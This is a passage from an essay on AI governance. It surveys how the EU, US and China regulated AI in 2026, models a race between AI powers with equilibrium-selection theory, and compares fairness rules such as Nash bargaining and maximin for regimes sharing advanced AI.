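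Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI rules will be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think governments consider AI too important to national security and economic independence to accept foreign rules, even if their own models are worse as a result. Because large models are expensive to build, friendly countries such as the United States and Europe may still harmonise some rules, partly to isolate China. Wider harmonisation would require something like a shared belief that AI threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do. They worry that companies will play governments off against each other until all of them have weak rules.

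### American, European and Chinese rules in late 2026

The European Union has tried hardest to move first. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the law the first comprehensive legal framework for AI and says it positions Europe to play a leading role globally. The act can apply to companies outside the EU if their systems affect the European market, which makes the law harder to avoid by moving abroad.

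An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo, who considers the act too demanding, points to the talk of competitiveness around the change and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

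The delay shows that other governments and companies can't treat every part of the act as irrevocable. But much of the commitment has held. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The amending law that introduced the delay also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

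The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its states are having a similar dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025. Companies want a single national standard, as expected when differing rules are expensive to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where the group's head warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

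The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from the Justice Department and the company xAI were pending. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a co-author of the leading House bill is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think the states may move faster than Congress. A federal minimum would stop states from competing to have the weakest rules, but companies would still face different rules in states that went beyond it.

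Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that China also has no dedicated national AI law. It regulates AI through other laws, sector rules and the courts. In September 2026 its Supreme People's Court told judges to hold AI developers, providers and users liable only when they are at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. The revised Cybersecurity Law added safety supervision of AI and, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity. Mondaq's *China Newsletter* (2026) lists new regulations against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction among the year's changes to Chinese trade law. Other governments therefore can't assume that China will let their rules spread unopposed.

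Fragmentation describes relations between the United States and China well. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the American government moved to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and that Congress was considering permanently banning sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lancieri and colleagues expected training data to become a more important bottleneck than chips, but chips remain central to this dispute. American policy has been less consistent than Lancieri and colleagues' account of strategic governments suggests. In December 2025, after lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia, the same administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy one of the company's advanced chips.

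The United States and the EU look closer to having separate local regimes. Their rules differ, but most companies still operate in both markets, although Apple and Meta have held back some AI models from Europe. Some EU and Chinese rules have also become more alike without a treaty. The EU requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling requirements as one reason Chinese enforcement intensified. Both face the same problem of convincing fakes, so the similarity doesn't show that either copied the other.

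So far, the prediction of fragmentation with bursts of cooperation fits the evidence better than worldwide harmonisation or a general Brussels effect would. But it was a fairly safe prediction, since almost any mixture of national rules and limited agreements would fit it. A harder test would be whether the United States and the EU start to accept each other's safety tests. That would save companies money without requiring China's consent, so if the two still refused, it would suggest that they value control over the rules more than the savings.

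## Which regime survives doubt about the other actors?

Two AI powers that would both rather hold back may still race because neither is sure the other will hold back. In the example game at c = 3, each country gets 7 from mutual restraint and 4 from mutual acceleration, so they agree on which outcome is better, unlike the two sides in the standards game. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets only 2. Whether it should take that risk depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back.

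### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game. They relied on two criteria. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that is best for every player, if there is one. Risk dominance takes into account what players stand to lose if they are wrong about what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does best against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy.

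Mutual restraint is payoff dominant in the example game whenever it is an equilibrium. But at c = 3, a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or accelerate expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 from restraint and (6 + 4)/2 = 5 from acceleration. Mutual acceleration is therefore risk dominant, so the two criteria select different equilibria.

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains a test that also works for games that are not symmetric. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to leave it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. At c = 3, a country loses 1 by leaving mutual restraint and 2 by leaving mutual acceleration, so the products are 1 and 4, and mutual acceleration is risk dominant. In the standards game both products are 2, so neither standard is risk dominant.

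The criteria can conflict because risk dominance depends only on how each player's own options compare, not on how good the outcomes are. Suppose each country received an extra 100 whenever the other restrained, whatever it did itself. Mutual restraint would then be worth 107 and mutual acceleration still only 4. But a country that accelerated alone would get 106, so the advantage of restraining when the other country restrained would still be only 1, and acceleration would remain risk dominant.

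When the criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. As van Damme explains, they assumed that rational players could rely on each other's collective rationality, an argument he does not find fully convincing. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, consider a related defence, based on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could communicate, so they can choose it without talking.

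Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Their example is a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people gain if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the other will accept. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

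Talking may not help much in the AI race either. Whatever the value of c, a country that plans to accelerate gets 2 more if its rival restrains than if its rival accelerates, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise. Robert Aumann used this kind of argument in 1990 to show that talking before a game cannot create trust that was not already there.

Harsanyi later changed his mind and put risk dominance first. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and from this estimates the theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. The solution is the most probable equilibrium. The new theory is based on individual incentives, whereas the priority for payoff dominance was based on what the players would want as a group.

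Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which subjects often failed to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the subjects chose the strategy that leads to the equilibrium that was both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

### How much trust restraint needs

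Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. If it does, restraint is better than acceleration by c − d. If it does not, restraint is worse by d. On average, restraint is better by

q(c − d) − (1 − q)d = qc − d

A country should therefore choose restraint only if q is at least d/c. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this threshold or apply risk dominance, but both follow from their payoffs. Restraint is risk dominant when d/c is below one half, that is, when c is greater than 2d. In the example game, d = 2, so c must be greater than 4.

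| c | Payoff to each if both accelerate | Confidence needed for restraint | Risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 80% | Acceleration |
| 3 | 4 | 67% | Acceleration |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | Neither |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | Restraint |
| 10 | −3 | 20% | Restraint |

When c lies between 2 and 4, mutual restraint is stable and both countries prefer it, but it is the riskier choice. A government that convinced its rival that c had risen from 1 to 3 would therefore end the prisoner's dilemma but would not make restraint safe. By contrast, with the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country does better to show restraint as long as it puts the chance of its rival doing the same above one in nine. A race that fits their description of a stag hunt can therefore require very different amounts of trust, depending on the payoffs.

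Lowering d also helps. If both sides believed in a prize-sharing agreement and it cut d from 2 to 1, restraint at c = 3 would require 33% confidence instead of 67%.

The countries may also disagree about the danger. If each knows the other's view, restraint is risk dominant under van Damme's test when d/c₁ + d/c₂ is less than 1. Suppose one country puts c at 3 and the other at 6. They need confidence of two thirds and one third, which add up to 1, so neither outcome is risk dominant even though the average of their views is 4.5. If the views were 2.5 and 8, the average would rise to 5.25, but acceleration would be risk dominant because the less worried country would need 80% confidence and the other 25%, which add up to more than 1. Persuading the less worried government generally does more to make restraint safer than alarming the more worried one further.

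### Six actors instead of two

Restraint becomes much more fragile when several actors must all hold back. Suppose there are six actors, one actor accelerating is enough to cause the full cost c, and accelerating always improves an actor's own position by d = 2. An actor should then hold back only if the probability that all five others will hold back is at least d/c, which is two thirds when c = 3.

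If the five other actors act independently and each restrains with probability q, the chance that all of them restrain is q⁵, which reaches two thirds only when q is about 0.92. An actor that put q at 0.9 would see only a 59% chance that all five restrain, and would accelerate. Even at c = 10, q would have to be about 0.72.

The required probability depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the other five always acted together, perhaps because they belonged to one alliance, a probability of two thirds would be enough at c = 3. If they were all likely to change course in response to the same event, the required probability would lie between two thirds and the figure for independent actors.

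Van Damme and Carlsson found that several theories of equilibrium selection agree for two players but diverge for more. The table applies these theories to this race. They all give c = 4 for two actors, but their values of c for six actors differ by a factor of 16.

| Rule | What an actor takes into account | c above which six actors should restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Product of losses (Werner Güth) | What each actor would lose by leaving an equilibrium alone | 4 |
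| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | Each other actor independently restrains with probability 1 − d/c | 8.2 |
| Global game | Any number of the others, from none to five, is equally likely to restrain | 12 |
| Resistance (Güth and Bernd Kalkofen) | Each other actor independently restrains with probability one half | 64 |

Van Damme and Carlsson attribute these differences to how the rules assume the other players' beliefs and actions are correlated. They find it counterintuitive that the number of players doesn't matter under Güth's rule. They prefer the global game because it derives the players' doubts from a description of what each player can observe, while the other rules assume a certain kind of doubt.

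### Slightly different estimates of the danger

In a global game, players are unsure which of several games they are playing, and each receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about it. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that in games with two players and two strategies each, even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

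In the race, the uncertainty could be about c. Suppose each country's scientists estimate c with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, every error in that range is equally likely, and neither country sees the other's estimate. Before receiving the estimates, both governments consider a wide range of values of c equally likely. Restraint then unravels in steps:

1. A country whose estimate is below 2 accelerates. It thinks the danger is smaller than the gain in position, so acceleration is better even if the rival is certain to restrain.
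2. A country whose estimate is 2.05 would need to be about 98% sure that its rival will restrain. But there is a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is below 2, in which case the rival will accelerate. So this country accelerates too, as does any country with an estimate up to about 2.13.
3. Each country can work this out about the other. A country whose estimate is just above 2.13 therefore has the same problem as a country just above 2 had before, and acceleration spreads to estimates of about 2.24.
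4. The boundary continues to rise in this way. A country exactly on the boundary thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it can never be more than 50% confident of restraint. That is enough only when c is about 4, and there the process stops.

If the true value of c is 3, both countries therefore accelerate. Both know that the danger is greater than 2 and that mutual restraint would be better, but each has to allow for what the other might think about its own estimate. More accurate estimates don't solve the problem, because even if the errors were a tenth as large, the boundary would still rise to about 4, just in smaller steps.

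Governments may not reason through dozens of such steps, but Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a simple rule gives the same result. A player estimates the danger, treats every possible number of cooperating rivals, from none to all, as equally likely, and chooses the best action given those beliefs. With one rival, this means assuming a 50% chance that it cooperates, and with five the rule gives the global-game threshold of 12 in the table.

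Exchanging estimates would help if the governments could trust what they heard. In an example by Morris and Shin, two players can tell each other what they have observed before choosing. Full honesty leads to the best outcome if each player gains from the other's cooperation only when it cooperates too. But if each benefits from the other's cooperation whatever it does, as countries in the race do, each has a reason to exaggerate, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Some informative communication may still be possible.

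Private doubts of another kind do far less damage to restraint. Suppose everyone agrees that c is 3, but each of six actors has a small, independent chance of having its own reason to accelerate, such as a domestic crisis. Restraint can still be an equilibrium for the rest as long as that chance is below about 8%, because the probability that all five others hold back is then at least two thirds. Van Damme and Carlsson use a similar example, in which each hunter might independently come across a hare. One actor's temptation reveals nothing about anyone else's, so these doubts don't unravel restraint. They don't select an equilibrium, though, since mutual acceleration remains one too.

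### Why a high danger does not guarantee restraint

In RAND's version of the game, the same process does not run in reverse to eliminate the race when c is above 4. The unravelling of restraint starts with countries that accelerate whatever their rivals do. The race could unravel in the same way only if, at some level of danger, a country would show restraint whatever its rival did. No such level exists in RAND's payoffs, because acceleration is the best reply to a racing rival however large c is.

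The game with private estimates therefore still has two equilibria. In one, each country restrains if its estimate is above about 4 and accelerates otherwise. In the other, both accelerate whatever their estimates. Morris and Shin's uniqueness result requires that each action be the best choice in some circumstances whatever others do, and here only acceleration is. Restraint is risk dominant at c = 5, but slight doubts about the danger don't ensure that either country will choose it.

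The missing case could arise if a second country's acceleration adds danger, which RAND's model leaves out. Suppose each country suffers harm c if one country accelerates and 1.25c if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then avoids 0.25c of harm by holding back, but gives up 2 in position. If c is greater than 8, it should hold back regardless of what the rival does.

The argument can now proceed downwards as well. A country whose estimate is a little below 8 knows that its rival's estimate may well be above 8, in which case the rival will restrain. This is enough to make restraint the better choice, so restraint spreads to lower and lower estimates. It stops where a country that gives its rival even odds is indifferent:

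½(c − 2) + ½(0.25c − 2) = 0

The solution is c = 3.2, and the boundary rising from 2 stops at the same place. With slight private doubt, both countries therefore accelerate when c is below about 3.2 and show restraint when it is above. At c = 5, the race is still an equilibrium if both countries know c exactly, but it doesn't survive the doubt. At c = 3, they race even with the doubt. If a second accelerator raised the danger by half instead of a quarter, the threshold would fall to about 2.7, and they would show restraint at c = 3 too.

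The result is similar in the version of the game where only the winner's carelessness causes harm. A country should then choose restraint whatever its rival does if the danger, c, is above about 6.7. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to choose restraint or not, a danger above 4 is enough to select restraint.

Such extreme levels of danger don't have to be likely to affect what players do in moderate cases. The players only have to consider them possible, an effect Van Damme and Carlsson call a "remote influence". In the AI race, this effect depends on whether both governments believe that a country would stop alone at some level of danger. Katzke and Futerman think a state should always race if its rival does, which in effect denies that such a level exists. If both governments hold that view, even very alarming evidence might not end the race.

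Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues link more firms to more danger, which gives some reason to expect that a second accelerator would add to the risk. But their model holds the industry's resources fixed, while a second national project would probably bring new ones, so we can't infer from the model how much danger a second country would add.

These results are also more reliable for identical actors than for unequal ones. Morris and Shin report that when many identical players choose between two actions, the same action is selected whatever form the errors take. In a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whether the large trader is better informed than the others. The outcome of a race between one dominant AI developer and several smaller ones could likewise depend on whether the dominant developer is better informed.

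### Common knowledge and public information

In the global game, both countries may know that c is greater than 2 without this being common knowledge. Common knowledge would also require each to know that the other knows it, to know that the other knows that, and so on without end. If estimates can be off by up to 0.1, a country whose estimate is 3 knows that c is at least 2.9. It also knows that its rival knows c is at least 2.7, and that its rival knows that it knows c is at least 2.5. The guaranteed value falls by 0.2 with each further statement and reaches 1.9 at the sixth. If c were that low, a country would accelerate whatever it expected its rival to do.

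Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows how hard it is to close this gap with private messages. In a version for the AI race, c is either 1 or 3, and only the first country learns which. If c is 3, the first country's computers automatically notify the second country, whose computers confirm receipt. The first country's computers then confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

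If the second country receives nothing, it concludes that c is probably 1 and accelerates. If the first country has sent one message and received no reply, the message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so the first country is less than 50% sure that the second knows about the danger. It needs to be 67% sure to hold back, so it accelerates. A second country that has received one message but no answer to its reply is in the same position, and the reasoning repeats however many messages arrive. If the higher danger were 5 instead of 3, a country would need only 40% confidence, and restraint could begin after the first message.

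Good public information, such as an accurate announcement, tends to bring back several equilibria, while good private information tends to leave only one. In Morris and Shin's model, players share a public estimate and each also has a private one. There is sure to be only one equilibrium if σ²/τ⁴ is small enough, where σ is the typical error of the private estimates and τ is that of the public one. Halving the public error makes this ratio 16 times as large, and halving the private errors cuts it to a quarter.

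Two secret national assessments that both put the danger, c, at about 3 would lead to a race. A joint assessment that both governments published and trusted would help the advocates of restraint by making it possible again, although it wouldn't ensure it. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation requires ways for the United States and China to share information and establish common knowledge. Public information can also do harm, because people give it extra weight as a guide to what others will think. A reassuring public report could make restraint collapse even if each government's own experts remained worried.

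### Other tests of robustness

Selten had proposed a different test in 1975, called trembling-hand perfection. It assumes that players occasionally choose the wrong strategy by accident. An equilibrium passes if its strategies are still best replies when such mistakes are possible but extremely rare.

At c = 3, this test doesn't help choose between restraint and racing, because both equilibria easily survive very rare mistakes. Restraint remains the best reply as long as the rival accelerates by mistake less than a third of the time, and acceleration does as long as the rival restrains by mistake less than two thirds of the time. Van Damme notes that an equilibrium passes every such test if each player would be strictly worse off by leaving it. The test can therefore rule out an equilibrium only in borderline cases such as c = 2, where a country facing restraint gets 7 whatever it does. Any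 chance of a mistake by the rival then makes acceleration the better reply.

Comparing how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand is more informative. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, do this with a measure that also works for games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever that player thinks the others will follow the equilibrium with probability at least p. At c = 3, mutual restraint is p-dominant only for p of two thirds or more, while mutual acceleration needs only one third. Shin and colleagues show that an equilibrium is the only one to survive if its p is below the belief potential, a number that depends on the structure of the players' information.

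Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a stricter test in 1997, robustness to incomplete information. They start with a game whose payoffs everyone knows, then consider all the games with private information in which the payoffs are almost certainly the same. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if each of these other games has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as they do in the original equilibrium.

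The exchange of messages shows why mutual restraint fails this test at c = 3. Suppose it is 99% certain that c is 3, and only one message in a thousand gets lost. A second country that hears nothing still thinks c is probably 1, so it accelerates, and even this small doubt keeps restraint from ever beginning. Mutual acceleration is robust at c = 3 and mutual restraint at c = 5.

Unlike the global game about c, this test favours restraint at c = 5 even if a second accelerator adds no danger, because Kajii and Morris allow for any unusual payoffs, including those of a government that would hold back whatever its rival did. Their test checks whether restraint could survive all small doubts, whereas the global game shows what one particular kind of doubt would lead to. Some learning models also favour risk-dominant outcomes, for reasons unrelated to what the players know about each other's payoffs.

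### Knowing how close a rival is

Governments are also unsure how advanced their rivals are. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, secrecy could make a race safer. If the teams were hostile enough to each other, disaster was more likely when everyone knew everyone's capability than when each team knew only its own.

Emery, Park and Trager found that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is (*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2022, a draft of work published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2024). In the 2016 model, the team with the highest performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery and colleagues add chance, so the weaker side can overtake, for example through an unexpected research idea. Their two rivals face the same trade-off between safety and speed, and may know neither side's capability, only their own, or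 both.

Learning a rival's capability can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut safety. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would do little to change who wins, while those who discover that they are close cut safety more. When even a tiny lead decides the race, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because only rivals who are nearly level still have much reason to cut safety.

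In the example game, a wide gap would have roughly the same effect as a smaller d. Haste would make less difference to each country's chance of winning, so restraint would require less trust. Learning that the gap was narrow would have the opposite effect.

Emery and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness accounts for more of the total risk. This is compatible with the finding that extra danger from a second accelerator helps restraint, because the two models divide the risk differently. In their model, a larger share for the loser means a smaller share for the winner, so each side can rely more on the other's precautions. In a version of the example game where each accelerating country caused half of the total danger, accelerating would add c/2 in danger and gain a country 2 in position. At c = 3 both countries would accelerate, because each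 would bear only 1.5 of extra danger from its own choice. Above c = 4 both would restrain, whatever they expected of each other.

The race for the atomic bomb shows that learning a rival is losing may not make an actor more careful. Emery and colleagues suggest that the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

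These findings complicate the case for inspections. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping to an agreement may also reveal how advanced its systems are. If the two sides turn out to be nearly level, and a small lead would settle the race, this information could make both sides less willing to hold back. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a country had complied.

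## Which regime is fair, and by which measure?

Fairness is easy to judge in the example game because the two powers are identical. In the repeated game at c = 1, constant restraint by both gives a larger total and a more equal split than letting one of them accelerate alone every fourth year, so any common measure of fairness favours it. Real AI powers differ in wealth, size and technical lead, and the regimes open to them may not divide the benefits equally, in which case different measures can favour different regimes.

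### Three regimes and four measures

Suppose that a leading AI power and the rest of the world could settle into any of three regimes, and that each would be stable once both sides expected it. Under licensing, the leading power alone builds the most advanced systems and sells access to them. Under joint oversight, the leading power still builds them, but other countries help inspect them and receive part of the revenue. Under pooling, an international laboratory builds them and every country uses them on the same terms. The table shows how much each side gains over its disagreement point, which is what it would get without an agreement.

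| | Leading power | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 20 | 4 |
| Joint oversight | 12 | 8 |
| Pooling | 9 | 10 |

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list four rules for choosing among outcomes like these:

- The utilitarian sum adds up the gains. The totals are 24, 20 and 19, so it picks licensing.
- The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the gains. The products are 80, 96 and 90, so it picks joint oversight.
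- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975 compares each side's gain with the most it could get under any of the regimes, which is 20 for the leading power and 10 for the rest of the world. Ideally, both sides would get the same fraction of their maximum. No regime achieves this here, so a natural substitute is to make the smaller fraction as large as possible. The smaller fractions are 40%, 60% and 45%, so this rule also picks joint oversight.
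- Maximin, or the egalitarian solution, makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The smaller gains are 4, 8 and 9, so it picks pooling.

The argument for maximizing the sum of gains is that a loss to one side is worth accepting if the other side gains more. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, so percentage changes matter rather than absolute ones. Moving from licensing to joint oversight cuts the leading power's gain by 40% but doubles the rest of the world's, so the product rises. Maximin gives priority to whichever side gains least.

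Economists also defend these rules by citing their general properties, or axioms. All four rules choose outcomes on the Pareto frontier and are impartial, meaning that the order in which the sides are listed makes no difference. They differ on three other properties.

| Property | Sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one side's payoffs doesn't change the choice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
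| Adding or removing a rejected option doesn't change the choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better options never leave a side worse off | No | No | In part | Yes |

Rescaling matters because payoffs have no natural unit. If we halve the unit for the rest of the world's gains, the figures double to 8, 16 and 20. The sum then picks pooling instead of licensing, and maximin picks joint oversight instead of pooling. The other two rules still pick joint oversight.

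The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks the second property because it depends on each side's best possible gain. Suppose someone proposes a monopoly that would give the leading power 32 and the rest of the world 1. The rule does not select the monopoly, but the proposal raises the leading power's maximum to 32, so joint oversight now gives it only 37.5% of its maximum. The rule therefore switches from joint oversight to licensing, which gives each side at least 40% of its maximum. A negotiator could exploit this by making an extreme proposal.

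Under the Nash solution, a party can end up worse off when one of its options improves. If licensing gave the rest of the world 5 instead of 4, the product of gains under licensing would rise to 100 and the Nash solution would select licensing. The rest of the world would then get 5 instead of the 8 it had under joint oversight. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this problem altogether, but it does so only if the other side's best possible gain stays the same.

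Nash proved that only his solution is efficient and impartial and also has the first two properties in the table. The proof assumes that the parties can also choose anything between the available outcomes, for example by lottery. This matters here because both sides would prefer one such lottery to joint oversight. With a 30% chance of licensing and a 70% chance of pooling, it gives them 12.3 and 8.2 on average.

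| Rule | Chance of licensing (otherwise pooling) | Average gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 20 and 4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 48% | 14.3 and 7.1 |
| Nash | 42% | 13.7 and 7.5 |
| Maximin | 6% | 9.6 and 9.6 |

Governments are unlikely to draw lots for control of advanced AI, but they might get a similar result by licensing some systems and pooling others.

### Should a stronger outside option count?

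Now suppose that the leading power builds more data centres, which raises its disagreement payoff, the payoff it gets without an agreement, by 6. The payoffs under each regime stay the same, so the leading power gains 6 less from agreeing to any of them.

| | Gains | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 14 and 4 | 56 | 4 |
| Joint oversight | 6 and 8 | 48 | 6 |
| Pooling | 3 and 10 | 30 | 3 |

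The Nash solution now picks licensing, and maximin picks joint oversight. Both choices have moved in the leading power's favour. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still picks joint oversight, but only narrowly, since the smaller fraction is 43% under joint oversight and 40% under licensing. The sum picks licensing as before. If the disagreement payoff kept rising, all the rules would pick licensing. The Nash solution switches after a rise of 4, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution after 6.7 and maximin after 8.

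One defence of this is that nobody will sign an agreement that leaves them worse off than having none, but that argument only rules out regimes that a party would refuse. A rise of more than 9 would make pooling unacceptable to the leading power, and a rise of more than 12 would leave only licensing. After a rise of 6, however, the leading power still gains 3 from pooling, so its better alternative doesn't by itself explain why it deserves more.

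The economist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, treats the Nash solution as a prediction of what rational people would agree to if they used all their bargaining power. On that reading, the move to licensing is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about fairness.

Rewarding outside options also affects what countries do before they negotiate. Measured from the original disagreement point, the leading power gets 12 from joint oversight and 20 from licensing. If it expects the Nash solution, a stronger alternative is worth up to 8 to it, even if it never intends to use that alternative. Under maximin, the same improvement would raise its payoff from 9 to 12, a gain of only 3. In an AI race, the obvious way to strengthen one's alternative is to race ahead before the talks, which an agreement is supposed to prevent.

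A threat can have the same effect as an investment. Suppose the leading power could cut off the supply of chips if talks failed, which would reduce the rest of the world's payoff by 4. The rest of the world would then gain 4 more from any agreement, the products would become 160, 144 and 126, and the Nash solution would pick licensing. Many people would distinguish between a country that has built something useful and one that threatens to do harm, but this distinction doesn't affect the Nash solution, which depends only on the resulting payoffs.

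Negotiators could also apply maximin to how well off each side ends up, instead of how much it gains. If the rest of the world remained the poorer side under all three regimes, this version would select pooling both before and after the rise of 6. To use this version, they would have to agree on how well off each side is at the start.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to set bargaining power aside. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He argued that they would give priority to the worst-off position, as maximin does.

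Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. He assumed that people behind the veil would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and would choose the highest expected payoff. If they have an even chance of being on either side in the example, licensing is worth 12 on average, joint oversight 10 and pooling 9.5. They would therefore choose licensing, which also has the highest sum. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, it ranks a regime that gives both sides 9.1 above one that gives 9 to one side and 100 to the other.

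Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree about how to choose under uncertainty because they hold different moral ideals, not for technical reasons. Rawls wanted to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and therefore left probabilities out. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, in which it makes no difference who receives a benefit.

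The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a position between the two, which gives extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else. In the example, pooling comes out best if the worse position gets more than two thirds of the weight, and licensing comes out best if it gets less. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that Buchak relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances, and that this assumption is untenable.

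The veil may also produce a single answer only because it hides what people disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes Gerald Gaus's argument that parties who differed as much as real people do would agree only on a set of acceptable contracts. They would prefer any contract in the set to no contract but would rank the contracts differently, so they would still face the problem of selecting one.

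### Fair agreements that enforce themselves

Binmore thinks Rawls and Harsanyi were both wrong about enforcement. They assumed people would keep to whatever they would have agreed to behind the veil of ignorance, and Rawls called this a natural duty. Binmore sees little evidence that people put justice ahead of their own interests. He points out that in laboratory experiments, nearly everyone who plays the prisoner's dilemma for money ends up defecting after about ten rounds.

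Binmore's alternative starts from the folk theorem. Early humans dealt with each other repeatedly, so many ways of sharing food were stable, and they needed a way to settle on one without a fight. He argues that a sense of fairness evolved to do this. There were no police to enforce the result, so the procedure for deciding what was fair also had to be self-enforcing, with nobody having a reason to cheat on it.

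The measure of fairness people use then depends on whether an outside enforcer exists. Binmore accepts that Harsanyi's reasoning leads to utilitarian rules if a leader or strong peer pressure can hold everyone to the agreement, but concludes that it leads to egalitarian rules if nothing can. Suppose, for example, that there is no enforcer and both sides choose licensing before they know which of them will lead. The side that ends up with 4 would like to repeat the choice in the hope of a better position, and nobody can stop it from demanding this, whereas an equal split gives neither side a reason to ask again.

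AI powers have no world government above them, so Binmore's argument would support something close to pooling between states. Within a country that has working courts, the argument is more compatible with the utilitarian sum.

Binmore's egalitarian solution divides each side's gain by a "social index", which represents how much people think that side deserves, and equalises the results, so the gains themselves can be unequal. If both indices are 1, pooling comes closest to this solution. If people come to think that the leading power deserves 1.5 times as much, joint oversight fits exactly, because 12/1.5 = 8. Binmore expects the indices to change over time until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution. Ideas of fairness would then gradually adapt to the balance of power, and their main benefit would be to spare people from fighting over each division.

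In a lecture published as *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), Binmore describes fairness as a way of balancing power, not a substitute for it. His main evidence comes from hunter-gatherer societies, which are small groups whose members watch each other closely. They share food, especially meat, very equally, but mostly because others would punish them if they didn't, and they hoard it secretly when they think they can get away with it. His present-day examples are also small in scale, such as who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes. He warns that our sense of fairness did not evolve for the problems of nation states, so applying his theory to a treaty between AI powers is a considerable stretch.

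### Companies and their stakeholders

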